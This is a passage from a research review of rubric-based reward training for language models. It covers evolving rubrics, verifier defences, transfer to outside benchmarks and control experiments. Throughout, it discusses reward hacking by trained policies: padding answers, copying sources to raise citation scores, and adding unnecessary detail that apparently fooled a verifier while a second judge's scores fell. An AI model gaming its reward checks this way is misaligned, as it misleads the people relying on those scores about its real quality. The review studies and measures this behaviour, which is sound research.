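Eliciting criteria by comparison raised the length-adjusted rate by two to three and a half points over human-written rubrics alone, so longer responses probably don't explain all of its benefit. But the fixed requirements did almost as well on this measure, at 30.3%, and are much cheaper. The elicited criteria had a clearer advantage on the other two measures. None of these scores directly measures reward hacking, because a policy can improve on them without exploiting its rubric any less.

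Some elicited criteria cover behavior that a rubric's author would probably not anticipate. For a question about synthesising a chemical, one criterion requires the response not to switch languages midway. In the same example, several criteria from the other version of the method concern neurons, which have nothing to do with the question. This may be a misprint in the figure, but if automatically elicited criteria like these entered the reward, a correct answer would lose credit for staying on topic.

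### Rubrics that evolve with the policy

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) changes the rubric throughout training for an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. For each question, a language model first writes permanent criteria from search results. At every training step, GPT-4.1 compares the policy's latest responses and adds more criteria. Some reward useful information that the policy has found, and others penalise flaws such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores.

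To limit the cost, the researchers keep only the additional criteria whose scores vary most between responses. They delete any that give every response the same score.

Without the evolving criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued. This is moderate evidence that updating a rubric helps, although new factual criteria may account for more of the gain than penalties for hacking. The initial search also improves the permanent criteria. In a shorter experiment without evolving criteria, training on rubrics written without a search lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while training on search-based rubrics left it nearly unchanged at 37.9.

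The direct evidence on unwanted behavior comes from a run on a single request for a survey paper on a language modelling technique. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The evolving rubric began to penalise the code, which became less common than with a fixed rubric. Someone requesting a survey has little reason to forbid code in advance, so the example illustrates the method well, but it doesn't show how reliably the method catches other problems.

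The rule for deleting criteria might also let old problems return. Once no response contains code, the criterion that penalizes code gives every response the same score and is deleted. If code later reappeared, the policy would face no penalty for it until GPT-4.1 detected it and wrote the criterion again. Permanently keeping a few penalties that worked would prevent this with little downside.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that reward errors matter most among high-scoring responses. This makes sense because a policy produces more of these responses as it improves. A rubric that separates terrible medical answers from decent ones, but gives a concise answer and a padded one the same score, stops being useful once most answers are decent. The paper therefore builds rubrics to distinguish between the best responses. Because a policy rarely produces excellent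 responses early in training, the paper uses strong examples from other sources. It reports that this method is highly effective for post-training. The method should help with padding only if the examples include strong answers of different lengths, so that the rubric's author can see the difference.

### Making the checks harder to fool

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the May 2026 paper whose reward drops to 0 when a response fails an essential criterion, also uses deterministic code to check criteria wherever possible. For the dragon invitation, a script would find all 14 exclamation points regardless of any claim about them in the response. When a criterion needs a model, the method gives that model only the context necessary to judge it. For example, if the verifier received only the riddle, a claim elsewhere that the response was perfect could not affect its judgment.

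These are sensible defences against verifier errors, but they don't add criteria missing from the rubric. The paper separately treats a few general problems, including repetitive text and inconsistent language, as critical violations. Padding with relevant-looking facts would be harder to detect with such a rule.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on the same rubric every time. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade responses to unfamiliar prompts. The paper measures hacking as the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, this measure includes credits that the policy gained earlier in training.

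Randomly omitting criteria could reduce the reward a model gets from exploiting a badly worded one. It can't discourage padding if no criterion penalises it, and if only one does, it may occasionally remove that criterion. RIFL's two generic criteria would therefore be poor candidates for omission.

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, so it tries to repair them before training begins. It presents this as a complement to methods such as random omission. A repaired rubric would help most with predictable problems, such as compound criteria that the verifier tends to credit after checking only one part. It would be less likely to cover unexpected problems, such as a survey paper that turns into Python code.

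## Do the gains carry over to benchmarks the model was not trained on?

A policy that pads its answers or exploits its verifier can score higher on the rubrics it was trained on without becoming more useful. Scores on other tests are better evidence of improvement, as long as those tests don't reward the same flaws. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the test differs from what the model was trained on.

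### What can change between training and test

A benchmark can differ from the training setup in five ways. It may use new prompts, rubrics written by someone else, another kind of task, a different judge, or no rubric at all. If a policy trains on requests like the one for hikes in the Ozarks, a request for hikes in the Alps would change only the prompt. A long conversation about a tax return would also change the task, and a script that counts the words in the response would replace both the judge and the rubric.

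A gain is less likely to come from exploiting the training verifier's blind spots if the benchmark uses a different judge, and less likely to come from catering to one group's habits, such as asking for headers in every document, if different people wrote the rubrics. But if a model fails to improve on a benchmark that differs from training in several ways, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

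The table lists this section's main tests, starting with those closest to training. Two of the experiments have not come up earlier in this report. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans, and *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained one to do customer support with software tools.

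| Training and test | Prompts | Rubric authors | Task | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI, own held-out prompts | New | Same | Same | Same |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, held-out AdvancedIF prompts | New | Same | Same | Same |
| RIFL, AdvancedIF | New | Experts instead of generator | Same | New |
| Surge AI, AdvancedIF | New | Same company | Adds conversations | New |
| Goel and colleagues, expert comparison | New | No rubric for overall rating | Same | People |
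| RIFL and Surge AI, MultiChallenge | New | New | Conversations | New |
| RIFL, IFEval | New | No rubric | Simpler instructions | Program |
| RIFL, Arena Hard | New | No rubric | Open-ended chat | New |
| Mehta and colleagues, Toolathlon | New | No rubric | Different software tasks | Program |

The number of changes is only a rough guide. A new judge probably matters more than new prompts, because the main alternative explanation for a gain is that the model learned to exploit the verifier.

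### RIFL's results on other benchmarks

He et al. tested Llama 4 Maverick on AdvancedIF and three public benchmarks, before and after RIFL training. MultiChallenge contains 273 multi-turn conversations with human-written rubrics. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check. In Arena Hard, which the group ran in two versions, a model compares open-ended responses with those of a fixed opponent. On AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, o3-mini rather than the verifier that supplied the reward judged the responses.

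| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Arena Hard v0.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 4.0 | |
| Arena Hard v2.0 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 0.8 | |

The last column is not in the paper. For a score p on a test of n prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

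A MultiChallenge score near 39% has a standard error of √(0.39 × 0.61/273), or about 3 points, which is as large as the gain. The gain is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is about 4.2 points if their errors are independent.

The improvement on AdvancedIF is nearly four times its standard error, so chance in the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain it. Scores rose in all three categories, with the largest gain on system prompts (9.1 points, or about three standard errors).

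For MultiChallenge, the estimate is a little too pessimistic, because both models answered the same 273 prompts and some prompts are hard for any model. A paired comparison uses only the prompts where one model succeeded and the other failed. The published percentages correspond to 102 successes before training and 110 after, a net gain of eight. If the verdict changed on m prompts, the standard error of the net gain is roughly √m. A gain of eight is therefore at least two standard errors only if m is 16 or less, as with 12 new successes and 4 new failures. Sampling a second response from an unchanged model would probably change more than 16 verdicts, so the result is consistent with a modest real improvement or with none.

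On IFEval, a gain of 0.1 points is about half a prompt. Maverick already followed nearly 90% of the instructions, and He and colleagues say frontier models have saturated the benchmark. We can't learn much from a score this close to the ceiling about whether the training helps with such instructions, but the score makes a large loss unlikely.

Training raised Maverick's win rate by 4 points on Arena Hard 0.1 but barely changed it on version 2.0. In version 0.1, GPT-4o compared Maverick's responses with those of an early GPT-4 model. In version 2.0, GPT-4.1 compared them with responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger opponent. He and colleagues report neither a margin of error nor an adjustment for length for either version. Length matters because longer responses seemed to account for most of the AlpacaEval gain from human-written rubrics in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment. Still,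 the scores support He and colleagues' more modest conclusion that RIFL preserved the quality of open-ended chat.

The group also writes that RIFL outperformed untrained Maverick "by a large margin across all benchmarks". The margin is large only on AdvancedIF, which the group treats as the test closest to training. Each score comes from a single run, and the standard errors above don't include variation between runs. If a second run with another random seed scored two points lower on every test, the AdvancedIF gain would remain, but the others would mostly disappear.

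### A small run on AdvancedIF's own prompts

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on AdvancedIF's expert rubrics. They used 321 of the 402 single-turn prompts for training and the other 81 for validation. The reward was the share of criteria that Gemini 3 Flash judged the response to have met, and the model went through the training prompts five times.

The policy improved and then got worse. Its mean score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. On the validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

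This decline looks different from the exploitation in Scale AI's experiments, where the weak verifier's reward stayed high while other judges' scores fell. Here the verifier's own score also fell, whereas a policy that had learned to fool Gemini would have kept its high score. Unstable training is a more likely cause, perhaps from repeating a few hundred prompts too often. A developer who trained for all five passes would have ended up with a worse model.

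Rao and Callison-Burch report the checkpoint from step 25, which had the highest validation score of the ten they tested. Choosing it this way somewhat inflates the gain of 0.039, because if several checkpoints are equally good, the one that scores highest on these 81 prompts does so by luck. They acknowledge this and note that they had no separate test set. In their favour, every checkpoint from step 15 to step 35 scored above the untrained model.

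They also generated new responses from both models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before training | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Mean score at step 25 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Perfect responses before training | 21 of 81 | 25 of 81 |
| Perfect responses at step 25 | 30 of 81 | 26 of 81 |

With the new judge, the gain in the mean score shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance. The gain in perfect responses, the only ones AdvancedIF's official score counts, almost vanished. The responses were also new, so the comparison can't show how much of the original gain depended on Gemini. It does show that a policy can appear to improve substantially on held-out prompts but hardly at all in a second evaluation.

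On IFEval, the trained model did at least as well as the untrained one on eight of nine types of instruction. The largest gains were 4.5 points on punctuation and 3.8 on detectable content. The overall improvement was not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.28). This test compares the number of prompts where only the trained model succeeded with the number where only the untrained model did. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 28% of the time.

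Responses showed no sign of padding at the chosen checkpoint. The average validation response shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. Many AdvancedIF prompts set length limits, which may explain why responses did not grow as they did in Scale AI's medical runs.

### From single prompts to conversations

Surge AI reports larger gains on other benchmarks than RIFL achieved. It used about 900 of its ComplexConstraints prompts to train a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering, with GPT-5-mini as the verifier. On the held-out prompts, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost equal to the 73.9% of a Qwen model about 60 times its size that did not receive this training.

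*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes this as closing a 60-fold gap in parameters. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the small model had been trained on the same kind of task, with rubrics by the same writers, and the large one had not. Surge itself warns that a policy could score well on such prompts by exploiting a judge it was trained with. A fairer comparison would use the outside benchmarks, but Surge gives no scores for the larger model on them.

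The results on those benchmarks are the more useful ones:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvancedIF** | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| Complex prompts | 34.1% | 40.1% | 6.0 |
| Carried context | 28.8% | 35.9% | 7.1 |
| System prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% | 12.4 |
| **MultiChallenge** | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |
| Keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% | 22.1 |
| Consistency with its own statements | 33.5% | 44.0% | 10.5 |
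| Using details the user mentioned | 59.5% | 65.3% | 5.8 |

The AdvancedIF gain is about five times its standard error, by the same calculation as for RIFL. The MultiChallenge gain is at least twice its standard error, and probably more, because Surge ran each model four times on every task. These results also come from a single training run, but chance variation in the test prompts is unlikely to explain gains this large. Surge says it did not use outside benchmarks to tune the training or choose a checkpoint, so it avoided the selection problem in Rao and Callison-Burch's run.

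MultiChallenge has a fourth category, which Surge includes in the total but does not report separately. If all four categories count equally toward the total, the fourth improved by only about 2 points.

The model improved most in multi-turn conversations, even though every training prompt was a single request. Surge's explanation is that both require keeping track of many requirements without dropping any, so a model that can satisfy 19 criteria in one response should also be able to keep following an instruction from the first turn of a conversation. In one MultiChallenge conversation, the user asks at the start for responses of no more than three sentences. Eight turns later, the user asks how to photograph the Milky Way. With four attempts each, the untrained model wrote five sentences every time and the trained model wrote three.

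This explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. On AdvancedIF, the gains on carried context and single prompts differ by only 1.1 points, well within the margin of error, so only the results on system prompts and MultiChallenge support it. Training might also have made the model check its work more carefully, which would help with any set of instructions. Surge could test its hypothesis by training another copy on equally difficult prompts with only two or three criteria each. If practice in tracking many requirements matters, that copy should improve less in conversations.

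Surge helped Meta build AdvancedIF, although *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* calls the benchmark "designed independently with different rubric authors". Different people may well have written the two sets of rubrics, but they probably followed similar guidelines, so a gain on AdvancedIF could partly reflect familiarity with Surge's idea of a good response. The MultiChallenge result doesn't have this problem.

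The change of judge was also smaller than it might seem, because OpenAI made both GPT-5-mini, which supplied the reward, and o3-mini, which graded AdvancedIF. Models from the same developer may share weaknesses, such as treating implied content as if it were stated. RIFL's test was stricter in this respect because its verifier was a Llama model.

Surge points out that its 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF exceeds RIFL's 6.7 points, even though RIFL treats AdvancedIF as close to its training data. Surge rightly calls the comparison suggestive rather than controlled. Its model started out much weaker, so it had more mistakes left to correct. RIFL eliminated a larger share of its model's failures, 14% (6.7 of 48.6 points) compared with Surge's 12% (8.4 of 71.8). Neither calculation shows which method is better.

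Scores from different groups are hard to compare even on the same benchmark, so only the change within each experiment is very informative. Maverick did far better than the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen on AdvancedIF, but on MultiChallenge it scored 37.4% in Meta's test, while Qwen scored 41.1% in Surge's. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because Surge followed MultiChallenge's official procedure and Meta used o3-mini as the judge.

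### Training on customer support, testing on other software

A model can't raise its score by fooling a judge if the test doesn't use one. The best example of such a test comes from CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts that Surge AI built. It contains more than 2,500 records, including orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. A typical task is to check whether the parts in a customer's order are compatible, recommend replacements and work out the new total.

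Mehta and colleagues at Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task. Each attempt ran in its own copy of the shop, so its changes couldn't affect the others. A language model then checked the final response against an expert's rubric, with criteria such as identifying that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The reward was the share of criteria met.

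After a single pass through the tasks, the researchers tested the model on 150 held-out CoreCraft tasks and three outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon, average of three runs | 18.8% | 25.6% |
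| Toolathlon, solved in all three runs | 9.3% | 17.6% |

τ²-Bench Retail is another simulation of customer service in a shop, so it is fairly close to the training. BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly. Toolathlon is the most distant of the three. Its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading assignments on a university platform, and it grades the model by executing its work and checking the outcome.

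Exploitation of the verifier does not easily explain the Toolathlon result, because wording that gets a language model to credit a criterion would not make a server run. The trained model also took more steps per task (33.2 compared with 27.9), which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration.

The average scores varied little between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points before training and 0.6 after. But every run used the same 108 tasks, so those figures don't show how much the gain would vary with different tasks, and an improvement of 6.8 points is only about seven tasks. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, which is more convincing because a single lucky attempt can't add a task to that count.

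This is good evidence that skills from one kind of software task carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that the rubrics produced the gains, because the model also practised using tools in about 16,000 attempts, and any reasonable reward might have taught it something. Mehta and colleagues did not train a comparison model with simpler rubrics or less realistic tasks, and they leave such tests to future work. In Surge's separate project with office tasks, Python scripts graded the work, and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon and 5.3 on τ²-Bench, which suggests that a language-model verifier isn't essential.

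Some results also suggest that the gains transfer in fields where the model only answers questions. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on science rubrics improved scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with no rubric. Scale AI's medical models improved on HealthBench with both a weak and a strong verifier.

### Expert opinions of research plans

Goel and colleagues tested whether people preferred the trained model's work, which none of the tests described so far measured. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a plan for achieving a given research goal. Language models wrote the rubrics instead of people. Llama 4 Maverick extracted each goal from a published paper, together with criteria for a good plan, and Claude 4 Sonnet selected the ten best criteria. The verifier, a frozen copy of the untrained policy, credited a criterion only if the relevant part of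 the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

For the evaluation, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, making 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. They also answered narrower questions:

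| Question | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

For the overall question, the experts judged how useful a plan would be to an average graduate student, not how many criteria it met. The result therefore shows that training on rubrics can produce work that knowledgeable people prefer. The improvement was moderate, with the experts' average rating rising from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale from 1 to 10.

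Goel and colleagues also report that all three experts favoured the trained model on 31 of the 100 goals and the untrained model on two. Independent opinions would produce about the same result. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model, regardless of the goal, all three would choose it for 0.7³ of the goals, or about 34, and reject it for 0.3³, or about 3. So although the experts were fairly consistent in their average preference, they seem to have agreed little about which particular plans were better.

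This may help explain why models were poor substitutes for the experts. When three frontier models graded the same pairs, the kappa between their majority verdict and the experts' was only 0.297. Averages over many goals can still be informative, but the low kappa is a reason for caution about the study's other results, which rely on these three models.

Training also transferred between subjects, according to those models. A copy trained on medical goals scored 15% higher than the untrained model on machine learning goals, in relative terms, and 17.5% higher on goals from recent preprints in fields such as physics and economics. It also scored higher on the preprint goals than a copy trained on preprints. The subjects differ, but the same process produced all the rubrics and the same seven guidelines applied everywhere, so a policy that had learned to satisfy the guidelines would improve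 in every subject.

The low scores for clarity and feasibility reveal a drawback of the training. Goel and colleagues had noticed in early experiments that rubric rewards made plans much longer, so they limited each plan to 750 words and subtracted 1 from the reward of any plan that exceeded the limit. This prevented long plans but not complicated ones. During training, the verifier's ratings of the plans' efficiency in cost and effort rose, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, which had helped select the criteria but did not supply the reward, fell. The experts' answers on feasibility support Claude's ratings.

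After about step 120, the verifier's overall scores also kept rising without a matching rise in those from Claude, the second judge. The plans gained unnecessary details, which may have fooled the verifier. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100.

### Losses and missing replications

Training that improves a model on its target benchmark can make it worse at other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors*, from August 2025, presents Rubicon-Preview, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. With only about 5,000 training examples, the model gained 5.2 points on open-ended benchmarks, particularly in the humanities, and scored 2.4 points higher than the much larger DeepSeek-V3. According to the abstract, it also kept its general and reasoning abilities.

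*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), by a different group, compared the released Rubicon-Preview model with its base model, using the same procedure for both. It confirms the gains on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena Hard v2.0, but finds that instruction following got worse on both IFEval and IFBench, another benchmark that programs can check. This doesn't strictly contradict the original paper, because a model can keep its reasoning ability while following word limits less reliably. But a developer who read only the original abstract would probably not expect instruction following to get worse.

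The group that found these losses was promoting its own method, so it had an interest in the comparison. Its method combines rubrics written for each prompt with scripts that check strict requirements. It raised the same base model's average over five benchmarks from 60.7 to 65.4, with gains on all five. If the result holds up, losses in instruction following are avoidable. The scripts plausibly help on benchmarks that scripts grade, but the comparison with Rubicon doesn't isolate their effect because the training prompts and rubrics also differed.

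The most important test missing for RIFL is factual accuracy, which AdvancedIF deliberately leaves out. IFEval's scripts wouldn't detect an increase in invented facts after training, and Arena Hard's judge would have to spot the errors unaided. A simple way to check would be to test the policy on factual questions before and after training. Surge also reports no scores for abilities other than following instructions and keeping track of a conversation, though it inspected pairs of responses by hand and saw no systematic decline in quality.

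No outside group appears to have repeated RIFL's training. AdvancedIF is public, but the expert annotations behind the generator and verifier are not, and the training used Meta's internal software and 32 nodes of H100 processors. He et al. applied the full method only to Maverick, so it is unclear how well it would work on another model. Rao and Callison-Burch's run is the closest thing to a replication, but it used a much smaller policy, an untrained verifier and partial credit. Surge has published the 75-prompt ComplexConstraints benchmark, but its data availability statement doesn't mention its 1,000 training prompts.

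The evaluation would be much easier to check than the training. If Meta published the verdicts for each MultiChallenge prompt, anyone could make a paired comparison, which isn't possible with only the percentages. Sampling several responses per prompt from the two existing models would also reduce the noise, and with 273 prompts this would take very little compute compared with another training run.

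## Is it the rubric that produces the gain?

A model that scores higher after training with rubrics may have improved for reasons other than the rubrics' criteria. It has also trained on thousands of prompts, received feedback from a capable model, and perhaps adopted a format that suits the test. To find out what the criteria contribute, researchers have to train a second copy of the original model on the same prompts with similar compute, and change only the reward.

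| Reward for the second copy | What it would mean if both copies improved equally |
|---|---|
| A reward model trained on preferences | Rubrics are no better than the usual method |
| One overall score from the same grader | The grader's knowledge produced the gain, not the criteria |
| The same general criteria for every prompt | Criteria don't need to fit the prompt |
| Random numbers | The reward didn't need to contain any information |

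In RIFL's main results, He and colleagues compared the trained model only with untrained Maverick. They also varied the verifier and the rule for combining verdicts, but all of those runs used rubrics. The gain on AdvancedIF is evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

### The same grader without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini the scientific ones, both using reference answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. In the control runs, it rated each response from 1 to 10 without being given any criteria.

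Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric reward achieved relative gains over the control of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The HealthBench comparison favours the rubric-trained model, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test and has neither problem, but the gain there is small. If the control model answered 35% of the questions correctly, a 7% relative gain would be about 2.5 percentage points.

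The rubrics also contained information from the reference answers, which the control didn't have. The smaller HealthBench experiment described earlier makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| | No rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. The reference answer alone added 7.8 points. The 12-point gap between having neither and having both (the top left and bottom right cells) therefore overstates the rubric's effect.

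Rubrics also seem to help even when the grader writes them, rather than a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini, the grader, wrote the criteria without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%, almost nine points above the control. That run used slightly more training prompts, which is unlikely to explain such a large difference. This is the best evidence in the paper that criteria improve a reward even when they contain no outside knowledge.

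The advantage was smaller when Gunjal and colleagues varied the grader and trained on their generated medical rubrics:

| Grader | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped with every grader, but by less than a point with two of them. The group also says rubrics make results more consistent across graders, but the difference is slight. The scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without.

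### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* covers the first three controls in the opening table. Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Small models answered each instruction with varying success, and Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways an answer could fail. These became the checklist, with a weight for each criterion.

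The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both on every criterion, 25 times each, and scripts also checked the criteria that code could verify. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without sampling new responses during training.

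In the controls, other graders chose the preferred response. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models trained on preferences. The "fixed criteria" grader was the same Qwen model, which rated every response for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. FollowBench and InFoBench test how well models follow instructions with several constraints, and the FollowBench column shows how often a response met all of them. The last two columns adjust for style and length.

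| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Fixed criteria | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

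The fixed-criteria score on FollowBench is doubtful, because its five published components average 70.1, not 72.6.

Training on checklist scores beat training on an overall score from the same model on all five tests, by 3.4 to 8.0 points. The checklist run also used scripts and many more scores per response, but neither difference seems to explain the whole gain. Without the scripts, the FollowBench score was still 73.8, and 5 scores per criterion worked about as well as 25 on IFEval and InFoBench.

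The comparison with reward models is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Training with Skywork, a reward model, made the policy worse at IFEval and FollowBench but left it better at open-ended chat than the checklist did. The chat result is plausible because chat benchmarks favor responses that people generally prefer, and Skywork learned from preferences. Skywork also identified the preferred response in 89.9% of difficult chat pairs on a standard test of reward models, compared with 80.7% for the checklist, but this better agreement with preferences did not produce a policy that followed instructions more reliably.

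The content of the checklist also mattered. When the large model extracted criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing any flawed answers, the IFEval score fell slightly below its level before training, and the FollowBench score reached only 72.8. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that these criteria offered less new information because the policy had already learned to follow instructions. Turning a request into a checklist therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement.

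### Rubrics for pairs of responses

Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, replaced a reward model with their rubric system while training an in-house model, keeping the starting model and data the same. Experts drafted the general guidelines and an automated search refined them, but Qwen3-235B wrote the criteria for each comparison. Qwen3-235B compared every response with one drawn at random from the same group, which takes far fewer comparisons than matching every pair. In another run, it used the same guidelines but scored each response alone.

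| Test | Reward model | Rubric, responses alone | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese Simple QA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. Without it, scoring each response separately with a rubric does no better than the reward model (an average of 74.4 versus 74.6), and comparing pairs gains about a point (75.6).

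Jia and colleagues don't give the size of the reward model they replaced, so the gain may partly reflect a more capable grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of grader noticeably changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same. Isolating the effect of the criteria would require another run in which Qwen3-235B compares pairs without writing any criteria.

The group's tests of judging, which involve no policy training, include a fairer comparison, in which both systems use the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rubric system, with that model as the judge, averaged 82.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for a reward model built on it and trained on 26 million preference pairs. But the rubric system scored lower than the reward model on two of the four, and it scored only 26.9% on the questions about precise instructions. Those questions are the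 closest to RIFL's task, so a small general-purpose model with good guidelines would be a poor substitute for RIFL's trained verifier.

### Imitation as a control

Researchers can also leave out the reward and train the model to imitate good answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes this comparison for two Qwen3 models, using example answers from the dataset that supplied the rubrics. The 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.0 with imitation and to 45.6 with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.0 to 49.9 with imitation and to 50.4 with the reward.

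These averages hide a large difference on GPQA-Diamond, where imitation lowered the smaller model's score to 36.0 and the rubric reward raised it to 44.7. On the other six benchmarks, imitation did slightly better on average. Testing only the rubric reward, before and after training, would not have shown how much of the improvement could come from the example answers.

Imitation did badly in the other studies. It lowered IFEval and FollowBench scores in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, and Gunjal and colleagues' model trained on expert answers scored only 20.4% on HealthBench, below all their reward-trained policies. How well imitation works probably depends heavily on the answers being imitated, so it is worth testing with each new dataset.

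### Better mathematics from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. One run used the most extreme control, giving each response a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1 regardless of its content.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
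| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Spurious rewards did not work this well for most other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually stayed about the same or got worse. The effect was also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all these models' training cutoffs, the rewards that ignored the true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

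Random rewards have an effect even though they favour no response on average. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Training therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does often.

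Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added less than 12 points, so more frequent use of code can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain.

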